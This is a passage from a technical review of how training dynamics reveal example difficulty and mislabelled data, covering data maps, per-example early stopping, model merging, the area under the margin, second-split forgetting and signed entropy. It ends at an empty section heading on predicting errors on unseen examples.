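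A single jump can also produce more variability than repeated fluctuation. An example that goes from 0.10 to 0.99 has higher variability than C unless the jump falls in the first or last 2.5% of the record. In a 200-epoch run, any jump between about epoch 5 and epoch 195 is enough. The ambiguous region of a data map therefore mixes examples whose predictions keep fluctuating with examples the network learned partway through training. Forgetting counts distinguish the two, and so does variability over a short window late in training.

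Long records have a different drawback for confidence. Suppose the network learns one example after 2 epochs and another after 20, both with a jump from 0.10 to 0.99. Their confidences differ by 0.64 over a record of 25 epochs, but by only 0.08 over 200 epochs. The order is the same but easier for noise to reverse, because the gap shrinks in proportion to the number of epochs, whereas independent noise in an average shrinks only with the square root of that number. The epoch of first learning doesn't have this problem, because later epochs don't change it.

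### A third of the data is always hard

Cut-offs add to the confusion when they label a fixed share of each dataset as hard, because they do so even if every example is easy to learn. Swayamdipta and colleagues took the hardest-to-learn third of every dataset, although they had noticed that the hard-to-learn corner was much emptier for WinoGrande than for SNLI, a collection of sentence pairs for natural language inference. Their rule produces more than 13,000 "hard" examples from WinoGrande and more than 180,000 from SNLI.

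Bishnu and Gondoputro (2022), in *Evaluating and Crafting Datasets Effective for Deep Learning With Data Maps*, applied the same cut-offs to SNLI after the same six epochs, but with DistilRoBERTa, a smaller version of RoBERTa. They then trained new models on each third. The table compares their test accuracies, in per cent, with the original ones:

| Trained on | RoBERTa-large | DistilRoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
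| All the data | 92.0 | 89.8 |
| A random third | 91.3 | 87.9 |
| The most ambiguous third | 92.2 | 88.9 |
| The hardest-to-learn third | 91.8 | 58.6 |

Training on the hardest third worked well with the large model but very badly with the small one. The DistilRoBERTa model trained on all the data got 89.4% of its training examples right, so it can classify at least two thirds of the examples in any group that size. Bishnu and Gondoputro suspect that wrong labels caused the poor result, and they found several in the group. But the original study also used SNLI, with the same wrong labels. Bishnu and Gondoputro trained one model per subset, so a single failed run could also explain the result.

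A moderate change in how many ambiguous examples are kept can determine whether they make a good training set. When Swayamdipta and colleagues trained a new model on the most ambiguous 25% or more of WinoGrande, it learned well. When they kept 17% or less, it stayed at chance level even after several restarts, although random subsets of the same size still worked. Replacing a tenth of the ambiguous examples in the 17% subset with easy ones fixed this.

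With a fixed limit, such as a confidence below 0.5, the hard group can be empty, but which examples fall in it still depends on the number of epochs. In the invented run, B and D are below 0.5 after six epochs, and no example is below it after 100.

### Six epochs of fine-tuning and 200 from scratch

Epoch 3 of a six-epoch fine-tuning run has little in common with epoch 100 of a 200-epoch run from scratch, though both are halfway through training. A pretrained language model already has useful features when fine-tuning begins, while an image network trained from scratch must learn them.

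An epoch isn't a fixed amount of training either. With the batch sizes that Swayamdipta and colleagues used, an epoch takes about 630 steps on WinoGrande and about 5,700 on SNLI, so their first measurement on SNLI came after more updates than the entire six-epoch run on WinoGrande. They note that one could compute the scores every few steps instead, as long as one leaves out the unstable first steps.

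Short records also give coarse counts. Six epochs allow at most three forgetting events, so C already has the highest possible count. An example that the network forgets only occasionally over a long run may not have been forgotten yet.

The most important difference is probably when training stops. A large network trained for 200 epochs usually fits nearly all of its training set, including examples it can only memorise. Fine-tuning usually stops before that point. "Hard to learn" after six epochs therefore means that the model has not learned the example yet, which is true of both B at epoch 2 and D at epoch 50. A network's capacity also affects the timing. Zhou and colleagues' small network took about 140 epochs to separate memorable from forgettable photographs.

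Learning-rate schedules make even two fine-tuning runs hard to compare if they differ in length. *Your Pretrained Model Tells the Difficulty Itself* lowers the learning rate linearly to zero over five epochs, so the first epoch accounts for 36% of the sum of the learning rates over all steps and the last for 4%. In a ten-epoch run with the same kind of schedule, the rate would still be at half its starting value after epoch 5. The first five epochs of that run would therefore differ from the five-epoch run, so one can't study a smaller training budget just by truncating the record of a longer run.

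With this schedule, the researchers found that the distribution of difficulty scores for film reviews labelled with one of two classes settled after the first epoch. On tweets that people had labelled as hate speech, offensive or neither, the number of easy examples rose only slightly after one epoch, and many difficult ones remained after the fifth. On XNLI, another dataset for natural language inference, the distribution changed steadily throughout.

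One epoch was nearly enough to show the overall distribution of example difficulty on one dataset, but clearly too little on another. Even where the distribution stabilized, the falling learning rate may have been part of the reason.

Their score also differs from confidence because it is the gap between the two highest class probabilities and does not depend on the assigned label. At epoch 1, the network in the invented run gives D's label a probability of 0.05 and the other class 0.95. The gap is 0.90, the same as for A at epoch 2, so D would count as easy.

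### Early-learned, late-learned and forgotten examples

Sorting examples by their pattern of right and wrong answers avoids some of the problems with variability. In *SOI Matters*, Vassef, Dabiriaghdam and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned BERT and the multilingual model XLM-R for ten epochs and divided the training examples into six groups. The table's last column describes where the groups fell on the data map of one of their datasets, in which the model had to recognise what a Persian speaker wants.

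| Group | Answers over ten epochs | Place on the data map |
|---|---|---|
| Always correct | right every time | mostly easy-to-learn |
| Early-learned | first right by epoch 5, and right ever after | from ambiguous to easy-to-learn |
| Late-learned | first right after epoch 5, and right ever after | hard-to-learn and ambiguous |
| Forgotten once | forgotten once and relearned | everywhere, most often ambiguous |
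| Forgotten twice or more | forgotten repeatedly and relearned | everywhere, most often ambiguous |
| Unlearned | wrong from some point on, without any relearning | mostly hard-to-learn |

The late-learned examples are spread over two regions of the map, as the formula for a single jump predicts. An example that the model learns at epoch 6 has high variability because half of its record lies on each side of the jump. One that it learns at epoch 10 has a nearly flat record, so it looks much like an example that the model never learned.

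The groups still depend on the number of epochs, as Vassef and colleagues acknowledge for the line between early and late. B, which the network learned at epoch 4, is early-learned in a ten-epoch run. It would be late-learned in a six-epoch run with the line at the halfway point, and unlearned in a three-epoch run. If a run continues, the always-correct group can only shrink, and the group of examples forgotten at least twice can only grow.

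Vassef and colleagues also counted how many examples changed groups when a model trained on two tasks at once instead of one. Some examples would change groups with a new random seed alone, so attributing the difference to the second task requires comparing these counts with those from a repeat of the single-task run.

They then tried several ways of using the groups to choose data for a second round of fine-tuning. The best one kept the examples that stayed in the same group in both settings, except the always-correct ones. For each pair of tasks, this raised out-of-distribution accuracy on one task by 0.4 to 2.2 points and lowered it on the other by 0.4 to 0.9 points. Those are small effects, especially since they picked this method because it scored best on the same kind of test.

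### Stopping training one example at a time

If examples settle at different times, a single epoch budget is too long for some of them and too short for others. Yuan, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Instance-dependent Early Stopping*, therefore stop training on each example separately. Let $L_i^{(t)}$ be the loss of example $i$ after epoch $t$. They call the example "mastered" when

$$\left|L_i^{(t)} - 2L_i^{(t-1)} + L_i^{(t-2)}\right| < \delta$$

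The expression inside the bars is the latest change in the loss minus the change before it. It is near zero when the loss has levelled off, whatever its value. The method uses this expression instead of the loss itself because examples level off at different losses, and the expression allows one threshold $\delta$ for all of them. The method still computes the loss of every example in every epoch but leaves the mastered ones out of the parameter updates. This cut the number of examples used in updates by 10% to 50% without lowering test accuracy.

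The word "mastered" is misleading. In the invented run, D's label has a probability of 0.10 at epochs 6, 7 and 8, so its loss is flat at 2.30 and D counts as mastered at epoch 8. B doesn't count as mastered until epoch 9, although the network has been getting it right since epoch 4. Shoeb, Tanvin and colleagues (2026), in *Theory-Guided Instance-Dependent Early Stopping via Second-Order Loss Dynamics*, state that the word refers to a stable loss and doesn't imply zero loss or a correct prediction.

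Examples may stay mastered without further training. Yuan and colleagues found that almost the same number of examples met the criterion whether or not the network kept training on them. This fits the earlier finding that a network learns most of what it needs for unforgettable photographs from the forgettable ones. But similar counts don't prove that the same examples met the criterion both times.

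Shoeb and colleagues replaced the hand-picked threshold with one based on the noise in the losses. If the noise in each epoch is independent with variance $\sigma^2$, the coefficients 1, −2 and 1 give the expression a noise variance of $(1 + 4 + 1)\sigma^2 = 6\sigma^2$. They set the threshold at a multiple of $\sqrt{6}\,\sigma$, with $\sigma$ measured at epoch 30 of 200, and required 15 quiet epochs in a row. The table shows the results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, where "saved" is the share of single-example updates that the method skipped over the whole run.

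| Training method | Calibrated threshold | Saved | Left out at the end | Saved with the original method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent, falling rate | 0.0160 | 53.6% | 87.4% | 49.0% |
| Gradient descent, fixed rate | 0.0025 | 29.3% | 42.0% | 49.4% |
| Adam, another optimiser | 0.0003 | 30.2% | 45.6% | 60.1% |

On the calibrated criterion, more than twice as many examples count as mastered when the learning rate falls. But with the original method, whose threshold does not depend on noise in the run, the two versions of gradient descent save almost the same amount (last column), so the higher count isn't good evidence that a falling rate helps the network master its examples.

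The calibration is the more likely explanation. The falling learning rate starts at 0.1 and drops by 4% per epoch, so at epoch 30 it is still about 29 times the fixed rate of 0.001. The losses are presumably noisy at that point, which makes the threshold loose. By epoch 200 the rate is below 0.00003 and the losses hardly move, so most examples pass, and an example can look settled simply because training has almost stopped.

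The choice of threshold matters even more. In a single run of each variant with the falling rate, a threshold of 0.001 and one quiet epoch saved 48.6%. Requiring 15 quiet epochs at the same threshold saved only 3.4%, because noise kept interrupting the count. A threshold of 0.0077 with one quiet epoch saved 66.6%. Test accuracy stayed between 94.6% and 95.0% in all these runs, so it is little help in deciding which criterion is right.

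Shoeb and colleagues also checked whether the network had little left to learn from the excluded examples. They sampled 300 of them every 20 epochs and computed their gradients. On average, 47% had gradients longer than the limit assumed in the original justification for the waiting period. A flat loss is useful for saving computation, but it's poor evidence that the network has little left to learn from an example.

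### Longer fine-tuning memorises the hard examples

The question of when to stop has practical consequences in model merging, which combines several models fine-tuned from the same starting point into one that can do all of their tasks. A common method, Task Arithmetic, adds up the changes that fine-tuning made. If $\theta_0$ holds the parameters of the starting model and $\theta_k$ those of the model fine-tuned on task $k$, the merged model has the parameters

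$$\theta_0 + \lambda \sum_k (\theta_k - \theta_0)$$

where the researcher tunes the factor $\lambda$. One would expect better fine-tuned models to give a better merged model. *From Memorization to Parameter Interference* tests this with eight image tasks and seven language tasks, for fine-tuning runs of between 2 and 2,048 steps. The accuracies, in per cent, are averages over the tasks:

| Model | After 256 steps | After 2,048 steps |
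|---|---|---|
| Separate image models | 88.4 | 90.0 |
| Merged image model | 72.7 | 69.8 |
| Separate language models | 78.2 | 81.9 |
| Merged language model | 73.7 | 70.1 |

Every separate group improved, while the merged models all got worse. Most other merging methods showed the same pattern. Plain parameter averaging did not, but it performed worse overall.

The paper's explanation is that late training mostly serves to memorise hard examples. The researchers scored the image examples with EL2N after only 32 steps, averaging over ten runs that they didn't use for merging. After the first 100 steps, the hardest tenth of examples accounted for more than half of the total loss. Examples with a large loss usually also have a large gradient, so these examples increasingly determined how the network changed.

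To measure memorisation directly, they then trained 40 models on each of the eight datasets, each time leaving out 30 of the 100 easiest examples, 30 of the 100 hardest and 30 of the 100 closest to the middle. The memorisation score, here based on the probability of the correct class, never exceeded 0.01 for easy examples and stayed at about 0.05 for those in the middle. For hard examples it was 0.21 after 256 steps and 0.45 after 2,048. How strongly a model memorises an example therefore also depends on how long it trains.

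This is one of the better results for early scores. A ranking from step 32 identified examples that later models would memorise, and comparison with models not trained on those examples shows that the effect comes from the examples themselves. But the result covers only the two ends and the exact middle of the ranking, so it doesn't show how well the score orders the rest.

The learning-rate schedule could partly explain the fall in merged accuracy, since the image models' rate rose and then fell during training. But the language models had a constant rate, and their merged accuracy fell too.

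The training examples that a separate model got right but the merged model got wrong also tended to be hard, with the hardest 30% making up more than half of them. Even so, removing the hardest 1% to 10% before fine-tuning made the merged models worse. The models apparently need to learn from these examples without memorising them.

Stopping each language model when its validation accuracy levelled off worked better than training them all for any single number of steps. With checks every 100 steps and a patience of five checks, the models trained for 485 steps on average, and merging them with Task Arithmetic gave 75.0%. The stopping times had a standard deviation of 350 steps, so the tasks needed very different amounts of training. Counting epochs instead of steps wouldn't remove the differences between datasets. For the image models, 2,048 batches of 128 make a little over four epochs on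 MNIST, but more than 30 on a dataset of 8,000 images.

### How to test an early ranking

The obvious test is to compute the rank correlation between the score at each epoch and the score at the end. For scores that average over epochs, some of that correlation is automatic, and it is easy to work out how much. Suppose an example's value in each epoch were pure noise, independent of every other epoch. The average over the first $m$ of $E$ epochs would still have a correlation of

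$$\sqrt{m/E}$$

with the average over all of them. That comes to 0.71 for three epochs out of six and 0.22 for ten out of 200. The remedy is to compute the final score from late epochs only, so that the two scores share no measurements.

The correlation also needs something to stand next to, and the natural choice is the agreement between complete runs with different seeds. This takes three correlations instead of one. The values here are made up:

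| First score | Second score | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Early, run 1 | Late, run 1 | 0.70 |
| Early, run 1 | Late, run 2 | 0.62 |
| Late, run 1 | Late, run 2 | 0.80 |

A correlation of 0.70 is better than it looks, because even a second complete run reaches only 0.80. The difference between 0.70 and 0.62 is what the early record shows about this particular run beyond what it shows about the examples in general, which matters for forecasting one network's errors but not for pruning. In real training runs, agreement between seeds is often far from perfect. On WinoGrande, Swayamdipta and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.75 or higher between five seeds, for both confidence and variability.

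With few seeds, showing the uncorrected correlations side by side is simpler and safer than applying the usual correction for noise to the early-to-late correlation. Li and Ni prove that this correction has an infinite mean squared error under fairly general conditions, even when the reliabilities come from separate seeds, because it divides by estimates that can be arbitrarily close to zero. Their own method corrects the correlation only if both reliabilities are significantly above zero, and then divides by cautious upper estimates of them.

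Groups such as "the hard third" need a similar baseline, because examples near the cut-off can easily move in or out of the group. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* provides one for language models through repeated sampling. The overlap between groups of problems (the number in both groups divided by the number in at least one) was 0.798 for two measurements of the same checkpoint, compared with 0.751 between training seeds.

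Runs with different budgets or schedules are best compared at equal training loss, because a fine-tuned RoBERTa and an image network trained from scratch are at very different stages of learning after five epochs. Late in training, a small number of hard examples can make up most of the average loss, so it helps to match the median loss or the training accuracy as well. Each budget also needs its own run with a complete learning-rate schedule.

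Comparing example rankings at equal loss, as well as at the same epoch, can separate a schedule's effect on learning speed from its effect on which examples are hard. If two schedules give different rankings at epoch 10 but the same ranking at equal loss, they differ only in how fast the network learns. If the rankings still differ at equal loss, and by more than rankings from two random seeds do, the schedule has changed which examples are hard.

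## Telling mislabelled, rare and ambiguous examples apart

A stable ranking by difficulty still doesn't show why an example is hard. Suppose that after five epochs, four photographs labelled "truck" all have a confidence of 0.1. One shows a plane. Another shows a steam lorry, the only one in the training set. The third shows an ordinary truck half hidden in heavy traffic, and the fourth is so dark that people disagree about whether it shows a truck or a car.

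| Photograph | Why it is hard | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Plane | wrong label | correct the label or remove the photograph |
| Steam lorry | rare but valid | find more steam lorries, or give this one extra weight |
| Truck in traffic | complex | keep it, and train for longer or with a larger network |
| Dark shape | unclear input | ask more annotators, or allow for both answers |

Deleting all four photographs would remove the only steam lorry from the training data, and giving all four extra weight would train the network to label a plane as a truck. D'souza, Nussbaum and colleagues (2021), in *A Tale Of Two Long Tails*, sort hard examples by whether more data would help. Uncertainty about the steam lorry is reducible, because the network can learn from more pictures of steam lorries, while uncertainty from a wrong label is irreducible. Most other methods aim only to find wrong labels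 without also flagging other hard examples.

### The margin to the strongest rival

Confidence depends on how much probability the assigned label gets, but not on where the rest goes. Pleiss, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Mislabeled Data using the Area Under the Margin Ranking*, therefore compare the network's raw output for the assigned label with its largest raw output for any other class. At epoch $t$, this margin is

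$$M^{(t)}(x, y) = z_y^{(t)}(x) - \max_{k \ne y} z_k^{(t)}(x)$$

It is positive when the prediction matches the label. Their score, the area under the margin or AUM, is the average over $T$ epochs:

$$\text{AUM}(x, y) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} M^{(t)}(x, y)$$

With softmax, the margin equals the logarithm of the ratio between the assigned label's probability and the highest probability given to any other class. Suppose a network gives the assigned labels of two photographs in a ten-class dataset a probability of 0.05 each. For the first photograph, it gives 0.90 to a single other class, so the margin is ln(0.05/0.90) = −2.9. For the second, it spreads the remaining 0.95 evenly over the other nine classes, so the margin is only −0.7. The first photograph looks mislabelled and the second looks ambiguous, a difference that the label's probability alone would not show.

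Averaging the margin over epochs matters a good deal. Pleiss and colleagues plotted the margins of one correctly labelled and one mislabelled photograph, and the two curves crossed several times during training. The running averages stayed apart after the first few epochs, which is encouraging for early detection, but this is only one pair. Rankings by AUM also had a correlation above 0.98 between networks of different designs, compared with roughly 0.75 for the margin without averaging. Those results are from CIFAR-10 with 40% wrong labels, where having two large and very different groups makes a high correlation easier to reach.

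The average margin (AUM) has no natural cut-off. On CIFAR-100 with 40% wrong labels, up to 40% of the correctly labelled photographs have a negative AUM. Pleiss and colleagues therefore set the cut-off using examples they mislabel on purpose. In a dataset with $N$ examples and $c$ classes, they move $N/(c+1)$ random examples into an invented extra class. The network can learn these labels only by memorising them. They treat any other example as mislabelled if its AUM is no higher than the 99th percentile of this group. They then repeat the process with a different group in the invented class, so that they can also check the examples they relabelled in the first run.

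Both runs stop before the learning rate first drops, because the network would otherwise start memorising the wrong labels. They also use batches of 64 instead of 256, because noisier steps slow memorisation.

On CIFAR-10 with 40% random labels, removing the flagged examples and retraining cut the test error from 43.3% to 12.5%. A network trained only on the correctly labelled photographs reached 9.7%. The gains on unaltered datasets were smaller:

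| Dataset | Share removed | Test error before | Test error after |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3.0% | 8.1% | 7.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | 13.0% | 33.0% | 31.8% |
| WebVision50 (photographs from web searches) | 17.8% | 21.4% | 19.8% |
| ImageNet | 2.7% | 24.2% | 24.4% |

Pleiss and colleagues suspect that most of the removed examples were mislabelled. The lower error on CIFAR-100 shows that the removed 13% did more harm than good as a group. But ambiguous images could have caused some of that harm, and a few useful rare examples may also have been removed.

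The method fails when the mistakes are systematic. Suppose 40% of the birds in a ten-class dataset have wrong labels, and the network gives each label a probability equal to its frequency among birds. If the wrong labels are spread evenly over the other nine classes, each gets about 4.4%, and a mislabelled bird has a margin of ln(0.044/0.6) = −2.6. If the wrong labels are all "dog", the margin is ln(0.4/0.6) = −0.4. A bird in the invented class, which holds one eleventh of the data, has a margin of about −1.8, so a cut-off near that value catches the evenly spread mistakes but misses the birds labelled "dog".

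A network learns a labelling mistake early when many examples share it, because the mistake is then a pattern like any other. Experiments on CIFAR-10 support this. When every wrong label was the next class in a fixed order, cleaning lowered the test error from 23.7% to 10.3% at 20% noise, but only from 43.7% to 41.3% at 40% noise.

### Wrong labels on data maps

The hard-to-learn region of a data map is an obvious place to look for wrong labels. Swayamdipta and colleagues found a sentence there in which Jason, unlike Joel, is deep in debt because someone managed money badly. That someone should be Jason, but the labelled answer is Joel. The researchers also show a mislabelled sentence from the ambiguous region, so the hard-to-learn region doesn't contain all the mistakes.

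Researchers flipped the labels of 1% of WinoGrande to test whether mislabelled examples could be detected. In a human check, 67% of the examples flagged as noisy were mislabelled or ambiguous, compared with 13% of the others. About a third of the flagged examples therefore had neither problem. The 67% also combines wrong labels with sentences that have no clear answer, and the two need different treatment.

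Discarding all the hard-to-learn examples in WinoGrande would be a mistake. A model trained on the hardest-to-learn third of the dataset scored 77.9% on held-out questions, compared with 73.3% for one trained on a random third. The dataset's labels had been checked carefully, which may be why so many of its hard examples are worth keeping.

### Forgetting during a second round of training

Margins and data maps both use the record of a single training run. In *Characterizing Datapoints via Second-Split Forgetting*, Maini, Garg and colleagues (2022) add a second round of training. They split the training set randomly into two halves and train a network on the first half until it gets every example right. They then continue training the same network on only the second half, testing it on the first half after every epoch. An example's second-split forgetting time is the epoch from which the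 network always gets it wrong.

Consider the four photographs again, all in the first half. The second half contains plenty of correctly labelled planes, and training on them pushes the prediction for the mislabelled plane back to "plane". It contains nothing like the steam lorry, so little pushes that prediction either way. The truck in traffic resembles other trucks, and they support its label. (Maini and colleagues don't study unclear inputs as a separate group.)

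They prove a version of this for a linear model with two classes, in which each group of examples has its own pattern, perpendicular to all the others. Take the model's output for an example, with its sign chosen so that a positive value means agreement with the assigned label. After $T$ epochs on the first half and some training on the second, it is approximately

$$\text{mislabelled: } \log T - s B + \text{noise} \qquad\qquad \text{rare: } \log T + \text{noise}$$

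Here $s$ is the squared length of the group's pattern, and $B$ is the total weight that the second round has put on examples from the mislabelled example's true group. As $B$ grows, the first expression falls below zero, while the second only drifts. If training on the second half continues indefinitely, the model eventually does no better than chance on the rare example, but it still classifies complex examples correctly. The proof assumes that the second half contains no mislabelled or rare examples.

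Maini and colleagues gave random wrong labels to 10% of the examples and measured how well each score finds them. The table gives the AUC, the chance that a random mislabelled example is scored as more suspicious than a random correctly labelled one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. EMNIST is a set of handwritten characters, and Imagenette is a ten-class subset of ImageNet.

| Score | Imagenette | CIFAR-10 | MNIST | CIFAR-100 | EMNIST |
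|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch of final learning, first half | 0.834 | 0.740 | 0.973 | 0.700 | 0.987 |
| Correctness, first half | 0.912 | 0.900 | 0.998 | 0.899 | 0.990 |
| Confidence, first half | 0.786 | 0.947 | 0.965 | 0.860 | 0.984 |
| Forgetting events, first half | 0.781 | 0.580 | 0.377 | 0.300 | 0.386 |
| Second-split forgetting time | 0.931 | 0.938 | 0.997 | 0.865 | 0.987 |
| Learning and forgetting times combined | 0.957 | 0.958 | 0.998 | 0.926 | 0.997 |

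A score from the first half alone beats Maini and colleagues' score on four of the five datasets, although they describe theirs as the best on all five. Combining both rounds does better. Forgetting events do worse than guessing on three datasets, probably because the network learns wrong labels so late that it has little time to forget them.

The second round is more useful for separating wrong labels from other kinds of difficulty. Maini and colleagues merged the 100 classes of CIFAR-100 into 20 and varied how many photographs came from each original class, from 500 down to about 30. The epoch of final learning depended strongly on the size of the original class, but forgetting time hardly depended on it. They also trained a network on a mixture of MNIST digits and CIFAR-10 photographs. It learned many of the correctly labelled photographs as late as the mislabelled ones, but forgot the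 mislabelled ones much sooner.

The method also worked for text. BERT was trained on one half of a set of film reviews, then on the other. By the third epoch on the second half, it no longer predicted the given labels for some sentences from the first, including "The bottom line is the piece works brilliantly", which had been wrongly labelled negative.

But a network can also quickly forget correctly labelled examples when training moves from the first half of the data to the second. In a task with only horses and planes, the first examples it forgot included planes against green backgrounds and horses against blue ones, because it had been relying on the background. The method can miss mislabelled examples that are rare. In artificial data, networks forgot these about as slowly as correctly labelled rare examples, because the second half contained no examples that contradicted the wrong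 labels. The method also depends on the learning rate, because a large network trained with very small steps can learn the second half without forgetting the first.

### Giving the network more to learn from

D'souza and colleagues tested more directly whether extra data reduces the uncertainty. They built versions of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 in which 20% of the examples had shuffled labels and another 20% were atypical. In one version, atypical photographs appeared once and typical ones appeared twice. In the other, the atypical examples had low C-scores, meaning that models classified them with low accuracy when they were held out of training.

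The extra data came from augmentation, which randomly shifts and mirrors photographs to create new variants. D'souza and colleagues trained networks for 60 epochs with no augmentation, augmentation of all examples, or targeted augmentation. The targeted version augmented all examples for the first three epochs, then only the 20% with the lowest current predicted probability for their assigned label.

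Without augmentation, atypical and mislabelled examples overlapped heavily in the ranking by probability, and the overlap grew during training until the two groups were indistinguishable. Augmenting all examples moved the atypical ones well above the mislabelled ones, though the gap narrowed near the end as the network began memorising wrong labels. With targeted augmentation, the groups stayed separate throughout training.

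The early epochs only determine the first targets. The intervention selects new targets every epoch until epoch 60, so the experiment doesn't show that a short intervention would be enough. D'souza and colleagues judge the separation from plots of the rankings and report no detection rate. Targeted augmentation gave higher test accuracy than uniform augmentation on CIFAR-10 (83.1% against 67.7% in the first version of the dataset) but lower test accuracy on CIFAR-100 (48.8% against 54.3%).

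### A detector that reads the whole record

Researchers can train a second network to recognise mislabelled examples from their training records, instead of designing a score by hand. In *Learning from Training Dynamics*, Jia, Li and colleagues (2022) gave random labels to 30% of CIFAR-100, trained an image network on it for 200 epochs, and saved the probability the network gave each example's assigned label at every epoch. Because they knew which labels were wrong, they could train a small LSTM, a network for sequences, to classify each example's label as right or wrong from its 200 probabilities.

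The detector also worked on other datasets without retraining. On WebVision50, removing the examples it flagged raised test accuracy from 78.6% to 81.4%, compared with 80.2% for AUM. On 100,000 clothing photographs from the web, accuracy rose from 64.2% to 68.2%, compared with 66.5% for AUM. These are single runs. On CIFAR-100 with 40% or 80% random labels, AUM did slightly better.

Jia and colleagues examined which epochs influenced the detector's decision on three mislabelled photographs. The first 100 epochs mattered more than the last 100, but the detector used both. In the second half of training, the probabilities of wrong labels fluctuate more than those of correct ones, and a record of only the early epochs would miss this difference. Jia and colleagues did not test a detector on such shortened records.

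### Entropy, with a sign for agreement

A study from May 2026 looks at how uncertain the network is, using entropy:

$$H(p) = -\sum_k p_k \ln p_k$$

The entropy of a model's prediction is zero when one class has all the probability and highest when all classes have the same probability. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tracked it on medical images in *On Revisiting Entropy for Identifying Mislabeled Images*. Early in training, correctly labelled and mislabelled images had similar entropy. Later, it fell steadily for the correctly labelled images but stayed high for the mislabelled ones.

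Entropy alone could not separate mislabelled images from hard but correctly labelled ones, because predictions for both can stay uncertain for equally long. Li and colleagues show two pictures of moles, one correctly labelled and the other mislabelled as melanoma, with almost identical entropy curves. The groups differed in how often the model's prediction matched the label. Predictions nearly always matched for easy images and rarely matched for mislabelled ones, while results for hard but correctly labelled images were mixed.

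The signed entropy integral (SEI) combines the two by summing the prediction's entropy over all epochs, counting it as positive when the prediction matches the label and negative when it doesn't. For example, predicted probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 have an entropy of 0.80, which is added to the score if the first class is the assigned label and subtracted otherwise. The values for a hard but correctly labelled image are negative at first and positive later, so they partly cancel out, while those for a mislabelled image stay negative. The cut-off is again based on an invented class, this time on the average score of its members.

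Under this formula, an assigned label counts less against an example when the network is more confident that the label is wrong. With two classes, a probability of 0.45 for the assigned label contributes −0.69, but a probability of 0.01 contributes only −0.06. Unlike the margin, the score therefore relies on the network staying uncertain about wrong labels, as it did in these experiments.

Li and colleagues used images of skin lesions, retinas graded for diabetic damage, and prostate tissue. They changed between 10% and 50% of the labels, either at random or in proportion to how often a trained network confused the classes, which resembles real mistakes more closely. They then trained CLIP, a network that matches images with text, as the classifier for 150 epochs. When 50% of labels were changed in the second way, SEI reached an F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) of 79.9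 on skin lesions, against 71.4 for AUM. At 10%, the scores were 47.8 and 43.0, so wrong labels remain difficult to find when there are few of them.

SEI scored higher than AUM on two datasets with naturally occurring errors. The first was a set of chest X-rays whose labels came from written reports and were compared with a majority vote of five radiologists. SEI scored 83.6 on it and AUM scored 80.3. On a version of CIFAR-100 with human labelling mistakes, SEI scored 81.4, AUM 74.5, and the best of the other methods 79.2.

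The most interesting results for early detection come from shorter stretches of the record. The next table covers prostate tissue images with half the labels wrong. Flagging every image would give an F1 of 66.7, since recall would be 100% and precision 50%.

| Score | F1 |
|---|---|
| SEI, all 150 epochs | 81.9 |
| SEI, first 75 epochs | 76.1 |
| SEI, epochs 0–49 | 75.3 |
| SEI, epochs 20–69 | 50.8 |
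| SEI, epochs 40–89 | 49.9 |
| SEI, epochs 60–109 | 51.0 |
| SEI, epochs 80–129 | 54.1 |
| SEI, epochs 100–149 | 56.8 |
| Signed entropy, middle epoch only | 66.9 |
| Signed entropy, last epoch only | 56.9 |
| Entropy without the sign, all epochs | 65.9 |

Li and colleagues recommend using the full run because every shorter window does worse. Among the 50-epoch windows, though, the first is by far the best, and leaving out its first 20 epochs lowers performance by about 25 points. This is compatible with their finding that the two groups are entangled early on, because that finding was about entropy without the sign. Disagreement between prediction and label seems to be informative much sooner, before the network starts to memorise wrong labels.

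The later windows may look worse than they are, because F1 depends on both the ranking and the cut-off. A single epoch from the middle of training did better than the 50-epoch windows around it, which is hard to explain if only the ranking got worse. The comparison also covers only one dataset, at one extreme noise rate.

Li and colleagues argue that SEI avoids wrongly flagging rare cases, since on prostate tissue the smallest class had the lowest share of wrongly flagged images, 14% against 22–26% for the others. But that class had about 4,000 images, so the result is weak evidence about much rarer examples, such as a steam lorry. They treat disagreement between experts as a separate problem, outside the study, because the method assumes that every image has one correct label.

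### How many epochs each distinction takes

| Method | Training behind the published results | Main distinction |
|---|---|---|
| Data map | about six epochs of fine-tuning | suspicious from ordinary |
| AUM | two runs to the first drop in learning rate: 150 of 300 epochs on CIFAR, 60 of 180 on WebVision50, 30 of 90 on ImageNet | wrong from hard but correct |
| Second-split forgetting | up to 100 epochs on each half | wrong from rare or complex |
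| Targeted augmentation | 60 epochs, targeted from the fourth | wrong from atypical |
| LSTM detector | 200 epochs | wrong from correct |
| SEI | 150 epochs | wrong from hard but correct |

None of these methods has been shown to work after only five or ten epochs, except the data map, which starts from a pretrained language model. The other evidence for early detection is indirect and consists of one pair of AUM curves, three photographs in the analysis of the LSTM, and the first window of SEI. This evidence makes it plausible that early training can produce a useful list of possibly mislabelled examples, at least when the wrong labels are scattered.

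Early epochs are much less useful for telling wrong labels from rare examples. At that stage, a network's prediction for an example depends largely on the example's neighbours. The network predicts "plane" for the mislabelled plane and may predict "train" for the steam lorry, and both predictions differ from the label "truck". Even a large negative margin doesn't show that a label is wrong, since the birds against a blue sky that networks mistook for planes were correctly labelled.

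Rare and mislabelled examples respond differently to further training. A rare example, such as the steam lorry, becomes easier when the model trains on more variants of it, and the model still classifies it correctly after a second round of training on other data. When a plane is mislabelled "truck", the other planes in the training set keep pushing the model away from that label. *DiscrimLoss* (Wu, Ding and colleagues, 2022) uses a loss function that first gives more weight to easy examples than to all difficult ones, and only later raises its threshold to let in hard examples while holding back those that look mislabelled. On CIFAR-100 with 40% wrong labels, some correctly labelled examples still had losses as high as those of mislabelled ones at epoch 80 of ordinary training.

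Unclear inputs are the least studied of the four cases. Without several human labels per example, an experimenter can't tell whether a method has identified them correctly. It is therefore better to have people check the examples flagged in the first few epochs than to delete them.

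## Whether early signals predict errors on unseen examples

People who use a finished model mostly care about its errors on data it did not train on. Early training could help predict these errors in two ways. Researchers can use how a network learns a training example to infer whether networks would get it wrong without training on it. They can also track how the network's answer to a new input changes across several points in training to judge whether the final answer will be wrong.

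### Measuring held-out accuracy for training examples

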